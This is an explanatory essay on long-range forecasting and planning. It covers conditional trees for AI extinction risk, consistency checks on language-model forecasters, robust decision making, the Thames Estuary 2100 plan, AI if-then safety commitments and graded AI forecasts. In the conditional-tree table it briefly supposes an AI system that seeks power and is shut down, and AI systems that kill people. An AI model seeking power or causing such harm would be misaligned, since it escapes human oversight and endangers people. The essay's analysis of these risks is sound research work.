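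Errors shared by two forecasts matter less when people compare policies, because they affect both forecasts in much the same way. Later research on similar policies supported parts of the teams' ranking, including the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The teams had ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but the later research found only weak evidence for such orders. However, the order the teams considered was stricter than most real ones.

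Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring for forecasts of risks to humanity's survival. They argue that this would be worth doing even if it improved planning only one to five years ahead.

### Finding early questions about a distant outcome

Instead of scoring the distant forecast itself, researchers can look for earlier events that ought to change it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch is an event that may or may not happen, and the end of each path gives a new probability for the distant outcome. The researchers built theirs in four steps:

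1. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability of extinction, and then for earlier events that had a reasonable chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.
2. They turned the answers into 75 questions with dates and precise conditions for a "yes".
3. They asked forecasters how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
4. They ranked the questions by how much the forecasters should expect each answer to change their estimate of extinction.

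In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.94% on average. They then considered two events together. In the first, a panel of experts concludes by 2030 that someone could soon make, at fairly low cost, a pathogen capable of causing extinction. In the second, AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat. The forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen and put the risk of extinction at 6.21% if they did.

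These figures also fix what the forecasters should believe if at least one of the events doesn't happen. Writing x for that risk,

0.94% = 2.82% × 6.21% + 97.18% × x

so x is about 0.79%. Seeing both events would multiply the estimate by 6.6, but the far likelier result would barely lower it. On average, the answer would move the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points. An event with an even chance of happening that raised the estimate only to 1.4% would move it more, by 0.46 points on average. The best question is therefore often about something less dramatic that could easily go either way.

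McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which gives the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that an answer should remove. The table shows some of the highest scores. (An aligned system is one that reliably does what people want.)

| Event | Settled by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response does little | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
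| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high, but alignment is very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about actual harm. The experts thought extinction far more likely and put more weight on alignment. For the superforecasters, the interview questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

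The ranking is fragile because only eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the questions, and each expert saw only some of them. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the superforecasters' score for the question falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

More basically, the most informative questions are also slow to settle. The experts' best question for 2030 would remove only about 1% of their uncertainty, and their two best overall run until 2070. The scores also measure what people say would change their minds, not whether it should. From 2030, researchers can check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would, but that won't show whether the new estimates are right. The public can now forecast the extinction question and four of the indicators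 on the forecasting site Metaculus, in its series *Conditional Trees* (2024), which has an end date of July 2100.

### Catching contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known, because the forecaster's answers contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a party wins, a trader can sell them one on each party, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1, since at most one party can win. The trader profits whoever wins, so at least one of the probabilities must be too high.

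Paleka and colleagues used ten rules of this kind. These three are easy to apply to a long-range forecast; the answers are invented.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 50% that a country will build a fusion plant by 2050, 60% that it won't |
| If one event guarantees another, it can't be the likelier of the two | 30% by 2045, 25% by 2050 |
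| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both | 50% for a plant, 40% that it would then make a profit, 30% for a profitable plant |

Their main measure of a contradiction is the profit that a trader could guarantee. For an event with stated probability a, whose opposite has stated probability b, it is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a result of about 0.01, where Paleka and colleagues start to count a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but they give nearly 0.06. The higher result is sensible because the forecaster is wavering between a 1% risk and an 11% risk, which would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster.

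Researchers tested whether language models that contradict themselves more also forecast less accurately. They gave these models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, questions that had all been settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, including those about conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

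The researchers built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent with one another. It did well on the rules it had been adjusted to, but not on other rules, and its accuracy didn't improve. Contradictions seem to result from poor forecasting, so removing them doesn't fix the underlying problem. A forecaster with a consistent but wrong view of the world, such as certainty that nothing will ever change, would pass every check.

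The checks are therefore better for exposing bad long-range forecasts than for confirming good ones. Researchers used the same type of check when they compared people's ten-year and 100-year estimates of nuclear war, and they found a problem in the non-experts' answers without waiting a century. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will settle by 2028, so researchers can then see whether the link with accuracy holds over about four years.

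### AI systems as forecasters

Language models forecast poorly compared with people until 2024, according to Paleka and colleagues, but several studies that year suggested that they could rival the human forecasts on public sites. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), later compared models with people on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Nineteen models read short anonymous summaries and predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more. A group of 346 managers did the same for three pairs each, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects.

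The best model's ranking, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had 0.19. The model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best investor about 67%. Averaging the model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, which was lower than the model's alone.

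The model's lead over the managers is clear, but its lead over the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also chose the best of 19 models after seeing the results. In a repeat with 26 other projects, the models' scores were slightly lower, and no people took part for comparison. The managers did better at finding the projects that raised the most. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the real top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks.

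Everyone made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the last campaign closed on 29 November, so the longest forecast covered four weeks. Newer models may well do better, but the test would still cover only four weeks. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that models may have less of an advantage over longer periods, when past patterns are a poorer guide.

None of these results, for people or AI systems, tests forecasts made ten or more years ahead. ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments for AI systems are ongoing, but both are only a few years old, so they can't have tested such forecasts yet either.

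Old questions would probably not test today's models fairly, since the models have probably read about what happened. Researchers could in principle train a model only on texts written before 1990 and ask it about 2015. That would test a 25-year forecast without waiting 25 years, provided that the training data contained no later text.

For now, AI systems are more useful for the work the other methods require. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews to produce their 75 questions, and they suggest language models could help write and filter such questions. A model can also answer thousands of linked questions in a consistency check, which few people would have the patience for.

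## Planning without relying on one forecast

A government that has to decide about a flood barrier this decade can't delay until it knows whether anyone can make good thirty-year forecasts. It can look for a plan that does tolerably well whichever forecast turns out to be right. Methods for finding such plans differ mainly in how many futures they cover and whether the plan can change along the way.

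### Scenario planning

A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold, written to prepare people for it rather than to predict it. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, when there was no record of such wars to extrapolate from. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970 under two planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack. Wack was a former magazine editor, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought him in to get the attention of its most senior executives.

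Wack (1985) wrote in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well for companies in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors had since become more frequent and occasionally enormous. One example is the official US forecast of energy use made in 1972, just before the oil embargo.

A bus company deciding whether to build a large depot could use a common version of the method like this:

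1. It states the decision and the date that matters, say 2045.
2. It separates what is nearly certain from what is open. Everyone who will be 30 in 2045 is already alive, so the company can estimate the number of commuters of that age fairly well. It doesn't know whether driverless taxis will be cheap, or how many people will work from home.
3. It combines the open questions into a few contrasting futures. Two questions with two possible answers each give four.
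4. It writes a story for each future that explains how it came about.
5. It checks the depot against each story and lists early signs that would show which one is coming true.

The company might learn from this that a large depot would be a waste in three of the four stories, and that buying the land but building only half the depot would be acceptable in all of them. It doesn't learn how likely each story is.

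The usual evidence for scenario planning is Shell's experience. One of its early scenarios anticipated the 1973 jump in oil prices, and Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" because they had already imagined it. This is Shell's account of its own success, and mental preparation is hard to measure. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) report in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted, had a far deeper effect on the company because senior leaders took more responsibility for them.

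Experiments are a better test than one company's history, and their results are mixed. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts estimate the probabilities of possible futures for countries such as Canada before and after working through detailed scenarios. Afterwards, their probabilities added up to well over 100%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to competing ideas, who were usually the better forecasters.

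Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with people who plan freight transport. After reading a scenario, participants became keener on investments that would be useful in it and less keen on those that wouldn't. Those who worked through several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments. The preference for flexibility is encouraging, but favouring investments that suit a scenario improves planning only if the scenario was chosen well.

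Scenario planning is probably better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for judging what is likely. It also covers very few possible futures. Ten open questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 combinations. A planner who writes four scenarios has looked at four of these, and a single detailed scenario, such as AI 2027, covers one.

### Robust decision making

A computer can check far more combinations than a person can write stories about. Lempert and Popper trace the method they call robust decision making to RAND in the early 1990s. One of them was working on climate change and the other on how communist countries in Eastern Europe could become market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could still be of use to a policymaker. The 2003 RAND study on the next hundred years applied the resulting method to very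 long-term policy. It has five steps:

1. The people concerned agree on what they want, which plans they could follow and what they are unsure about.
2. A computer model calculates how each plan would do under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. For each future, the analysts work out every plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. They pick a plan whose regret is low in most futures and search for the futures in which it does badly.
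5. They change the plan to cope with those futures and run the model again.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts planning that doesn't rely on one forecast with the usual practice of using models to describe one best-estimate future.

A small example shows how regret works. A city has three possible transport plans, and the technology may change slowly, at a medium pace or fast. Each cell gives the plan's payoff, with its regret in brackets.

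| Plan | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | −10 (18) | 18 |
| B | 2 (8) | 5 (1) | 8 (0) | 8 |
| C | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 4 (4) | 4 |

If change is fast, plan A loses 10 and plan B gains 8, so A's regret is 18. Plan C is never more than 4 behind the best choice. A city that wants to minimize its largest regret will choose C.

That may be the wrong choice if the city knows something about the odds. Suppose slow change has an 80% chance and the other two have 10% each. The average payoffs of A and C are then

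A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.4

C: 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.6

Plan A is better than Plan C by 0.8 on average. Choosing C is reasonable if a loss of 10 would bankrupt the city, but wasteful if the city could easily absorb that loss.

The city can combine the two approaches. If medium and fast change are equally likely, A has the higher average only when the chance of slow change is above 8/11, or about 73%, so the city doesn't need an exact probability. If its experts' estimates range from 30% to 60%, C has the higher average under all of them, despite the wide disagreement. If the estimates range from 60% to 90%, the disagreement affects the choice, and the city has to weigh the risk of a large loss.

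An odd weakness of minimising the largest regret is that adding a plan the city rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a consultant proposes plan D, which yields −5 if change is slow, 0 if it is medium and 20 if it is fast. The best possible result under fast change is now 20, so C's largest regret rises from 4 to 16. B's rises only to 12, and D's is 15. Under this rule, the city should now switch from C to B, although the results of B and C have not changed and the city still rejects D.

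Analysts can avoid this by counting the share of futures in which a plan gives an acceptable result, but that share depends on which futures they simulate. If they run 900 futures with fast change and 100 with slow change, plans suited to fast change will look robust even if fast change is very unlikely. Their choice of futures therefore acts as an unstated set of probabilities. Running the model more times also won't reveal an effect that everyone overlooked when building it.

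In the example, the city chooses once and keeps to its plan. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) prefer policies with a built-in way to adjust. Their example for climate change is a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but relaxes the cuts if they become too expensive.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for water management whose main purpose is to plan for adjustment. The planner commits to a few actions now and prepares a framework for choosing later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add that any action may stop working once conditions have changed enough, a moment called an adaptation tipping point. The possible sequences of actions look like a metro map, with certain stations where the planner can switch from one sequence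 to another.

1. The planner decides what the plan has to achieve, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below one in 1,000.
2. The planner finds out how far conditions can change before the present arrangements fail to achieve it.
3. The planner does the same for each possible replacement.
4. The planner joins the actions into routes and marks where an early step would block a useful later one.
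5. The planner chooses a first step that leaves good routes open, and fixes a trigger for each later step.

The limits in steps 2 and 3 are conditions, not dates. An engineer may know that a sea wall will work until the sea has risen 50 cm, without knowing whether that will happen in 2070 or 2120.

The trigger has to come before the limit, because building a replacement takes time:

trigger = limit − (rate of change × lead time)

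Suppose a new wall takes 30 years to plan and build, and must be finished by the time the sea has risen 50 cm. If the sea is rising by half a centimetre a year, work has to start when it has risen 35 cm (50 − 0.5 × 30). If it is rising by a full centimetre a year, work has to start at 20 cm. A planner who waits until 35 cm, and finds that the sea is by then rising by a centimetre a year, will finish the wall 15 years late. Planners using this method therefore still need a forecast, but it only has to cover the lead time.

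Pathways work poorly when conditions change suddenly or can't be measured. There is also little evidence on whether they lead to better decisions; Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), who have worked on such plans themselves, cite a finding that researchers have done very little to evaluate how useful they are in practice. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and London's flood defences are one of the best documented.

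### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. England's Environment Agency closes it when a storm or a very high tide threatens the city. The barrier opened in the early 1980s, and its engineers designed it to last until 2030. In the early 2000s the agency began planning for the rest of the century, partly because a major change to the defences would take an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024).

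The planners started from the defences instead of a climate forecast. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world* lists the limits the planners looked for. One was the point at which the river walls would no longer be high enough. Another was the rise in sea level at which the barrier would stop protecting London against a flood with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. The planners also asked how far engineers could extend that limit by modifying the barrier. If the sea rose 5 metres, it would become difficult to protect London in its current form, and people might have to leave some areas.

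The planners then put together routes that could deal with anything from the most likely rise to an extreme one. They first assumed that the highest water levels could increase by as much as 4.2 metres by 2100. Later research cut this maximum to 2.7 metres and put the most likely increase at 90 cm. The new figures refined the plan but didn't change its near-term recommendations. This is good evidence that the early steps didn't depend on one forecast, although an upward revision would have been a harder test.

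The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out the current deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Walls downstream of the barrier are higher, and the agency has chosen how to upgrade or replace the barrier |
| 2050 | Walls upstream are higher, and the agency has the land for a new barrier |
| 2070 | The upgraded or new barrier is working |
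| 2120 | A barrier with locks and a second set of gates is working |

The agency has seven options for 2070, and four of them have very similar costs and benefits. Three options include locks, which would let ships through while the gates are closed. They cost more, and the expected rise in sea level doesn't yet justify them, so the agency can postpone that expense.

Deciding later is valuable because it keeps the other options open, but until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all of them. Many others want land in the estuary. The agency is looking at one area of 4 square kilometres and another of 7.

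Every five years the Environment Agency checks things such as the sea level, the number of homes at risk and the condition of the defences, and every ten years it revises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The first full revision, in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it also moved the date for choosing a new barrier from 2050 to 2040. The new barrier was still due in 2070, but the agency now allowed 30 years instead of 20 for planning, approval and construction.

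The plan also depends on how often the barrier closes. The barrier needs regular maintenance, and the Environment Agency says crews won't have enough time for it if closures average more than 50 a year. Closures reached 50 for the first time in the very wet winter of 2013–14, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). Some of the extra closures are the agency's choice, because it also uses the gates to reduce river flooding in west London, which wasn't their original purpose. It plans to change this practice in 2035 so that the barrier can last until 2070. Higher walls upstream would also help, since the agency could then let higher tides through.

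The 2021 monitoring review found that sea levels were rising at about the rate the plan expected. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) took this to mean that the 2070 date could remain. But the review found that the defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change, and that the agency needed to understand the barrier's closures better.

In August 2026 the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review. The same month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected (relayed by Greenwich Wire, 2026). Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion, more than twice the earlier public estimates, and take up to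 30 years to build.

Subtracting the lead time from each date gives the latest year for a decision:

| Replacement needed by | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

If the most pessimistic figures are right, the time to decide passed six years ago. Those figures come from officials who spoke to a newspaper, and the published plan gives 2070, so it is too early to say that the plan has failed. Its monitoring detected that the gates were wearing out early. The sea was rising on schedule, so a planner who had watched only the sea level would have seen no reason to hurry.

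The plan also depends on private owners, who are responsible for most of the walls upstream and whom the agency doesn't control. Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether it can get enough of them to act. Triggers can help a government decide when to build, but they don't provide the money, and nobody has yet found the £20 billion.

### If-then commitments for AI

Some AI companies have adopted rules with a similar structure, known as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer stops training or holds back the model until it is.

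A developer might, for example, test whether a model gives someone with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer has to protect the model against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. A complete commitment specifies the test, the result that triggers the safeguards, the safeguards themselves, and what happens if they are missing.

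Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to forecast when the capability will arrive. People who expect it in two years and people who expect it in twenty can accept the same rule, since it requires little beyond testing until a model has the capability.

But an AI model's capabilities are harder to measure than sea level. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. A developer can allow for this by adding safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule the capability out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them.

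In its first policy of this kind, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and reports about the risks of the company's models.

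Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company could make things worse, because developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. This is a serious argument. If a company pauses alone for nine months to build a safeguard, and its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival will release a similar model six months before the safeguard is ready, perhaps without one of its own.

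Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A critic can fairly reply that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so the new policy removes the promise when it mattered most. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. If pausing alone was always going to be harmful, the original pledge reassured the public and lawmakers more than it should have.

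Anthropic and the critic are answering different questions. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good once rivals have caught up, but the critic is right that outsiders can't rely on a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

### What makes a trigger bind

The Environment Agency wants the defences to work, so it has a reason to act on a warning that they are wearing out. An AI developer whose trigger is met has to stop doing something profitable. If nobody else enforces its if-then commitment, the developer still earns more by breaking it, just as a firm in the earlier example of two firms racing to release a product earned more by hurrying when it had only promised to wait.

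Outside testers would help, since a company that grades its own tests can always find a reason to rerun them. But even reliable results don't force a company to act. It has to act only if breaking the rule would leave it worse off than following it, which usually takes a law or a contract with a large enough penalty. A law can also apply to every developer in a country at once, which answers much of Anthropic's objection, though the objection still holds for rivals abroad.

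Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change a rule. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, much as the sea level was an incomplete guide to how long the Thames Barrier would last. As a compromise, a company could commit to giving a year's notice before any weakening of its policy takes effect. It could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't drop a safeguard in the same week that a model crossed the threshold.

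### Leaving enough time to act

Even a binding trigger is useless if it comes too late. The formula for the sea wall assumes steady change. If a capability doubles at regular intervals, the calculation becomes

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a measure of some capability doubles every four months and the safeguard against that capability takes a year to build. The measure doubles three times in that year, so the developer has to start work when it is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the developer tests its models only every four months, it may miss a further doubling, so the trigger for starting work has to be at one-sixteenth. If progress then speeds up to a doubling every three months, with the same gap between tests, the trigger has to be at about one-fortieth.

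A trigger that early will go off while the model is still plainly harmless. Managers will see a costly requirement and no danger, and some will press for a higher threshold. Some of these alarms will also be false, because the capability may level off before it becomes dangerous. A later trigger avoids these problems but may force the developer to choose between pausing for months and going ahead without protections.

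The developer can ease the problem by shortening the lead time. Protecting a data centre against theft by a foreign government could take years, while software that blocks dangerous requests might take only months. The developer can begin the slow work before any test shows that it is needed, just as the Environment Agency has to secure land for barriers it may never build.

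## How forecasts about AI have turned out

A developer who starts building a safeguard when a model reaches one-eighth of the dangerous level is relying on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Enough forecasts of this kind have come due that AI forecasters now have a short track record. Nearly all the graded forecasts were made no more than five years ahead, and many only one year ahead.

### A tournament in 2022

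In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the 172 questions that have since come due.

Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. In three questions, they forecast the best AI score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. In a fourth, they forecast when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

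| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

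The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

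Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". These baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the "trend continues" baseline.

The institute found no clear link between how well people did on the 38 short-run questions and how worried they were about disasters by 2100. It had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

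### Forecasts for the end of 2025

For a later survey, the AI Digest, a website and newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress only one year ahead, during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

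| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
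| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were more accurate than a prediction of no change on all five benchmarks, and almost exactly right on two. They were also more accurate on revenue, although the true figure was nearly twice their forecast. The revenue figure they started from was a few months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have closed only part of the gap. On public concern, a prediction of no change would have been far more accurate than theirs.

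The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time.

Epoch AI suggests that people forecast AI's real-world effects less accurately than they forecast benchmark scores partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only five benchmarks and a few other questions. The respondents also followed AI unusually closely, so their success on benchmarks doesn't show that the superforecasters of 2022 would have done as well forecasting one year ahead.

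### When machines will do every task

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median answer was 2061. The table shows later answers, as well as answers to a second question about when machines could take over every occupation. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review.

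| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues report a 13-year shift between the first two surveys, though the rounded dates are 12 years apart. The latest median, 2042, reflects what researchers thought in December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

The dates in the two columns should be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, yet in 2024 they were 56 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But according to Portfolio, the question was when every occupation could be automated, not when it would be, and the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure what causes the gap.

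Smaller changes in wording also matter. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the event stays the same. That is as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023, so a difference between the dates in two surveys may mostly reflect their wording. The AI Impacts series is better evidence of a real change of mind, because its definition stayed the same.

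The date researchers forecast has moved earlier in three surveys running. Forecasters who use evidence well should be about as likely to revise in one direction as the other. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only a hint that researchers have been too slow to update. The latest survey's sample is another weakness. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

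Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, forecasts on the Metaculus website for some general AI milestones had also moved closer, from about 50 years away to about five. They warn that too few forecasts of general AI have come due for anyone to judge how well calibrated the forecasters are.

### Two scenarios

In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The verdict isn't independent, because its writer worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario.

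That scenario, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

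The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, events in 2025 moved at 65% of the pace in the group's own AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, something the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

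The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting them equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors preferred to average by category because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. One of their published graphs also misstated their model's forecast. Task lengths were growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace the model implied.

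In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% and settled on about 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because the authors had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

The scenario's misses were mostly about people and governments. It had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened. Its biggest error was on public attention to AI, as measured by the survey its authors chose. It also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the real gap between the top US companies was two months at most. The main miss outside these areas was revenue, which was ahead of the scenario and had since pulled further ahead, according to a comment by one of the authors on the blog Second Thoughts.

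### Forecasts that came too early

Panels and surveys tended to expect too little from AI, but some well-known people in the industry expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several forecasts for that year. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an AI able to prove theorems as well as he could. None of these predictions had come true by the end of 2025, although the article calls Musk's only "mostly false" because AI was better than people at some things and worse at others.

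McLaughlin's forecast is the easiest to score. It scores 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% but not disastrous, because he gave himself a 40% chance of being wrong. Musk said "probably", so a grader has to guess what probability he meant.

By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It counted only the forecast about the olympiad gold medal as correct. The site tracks only the most prominent public predictions, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

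### From hours to a month of work

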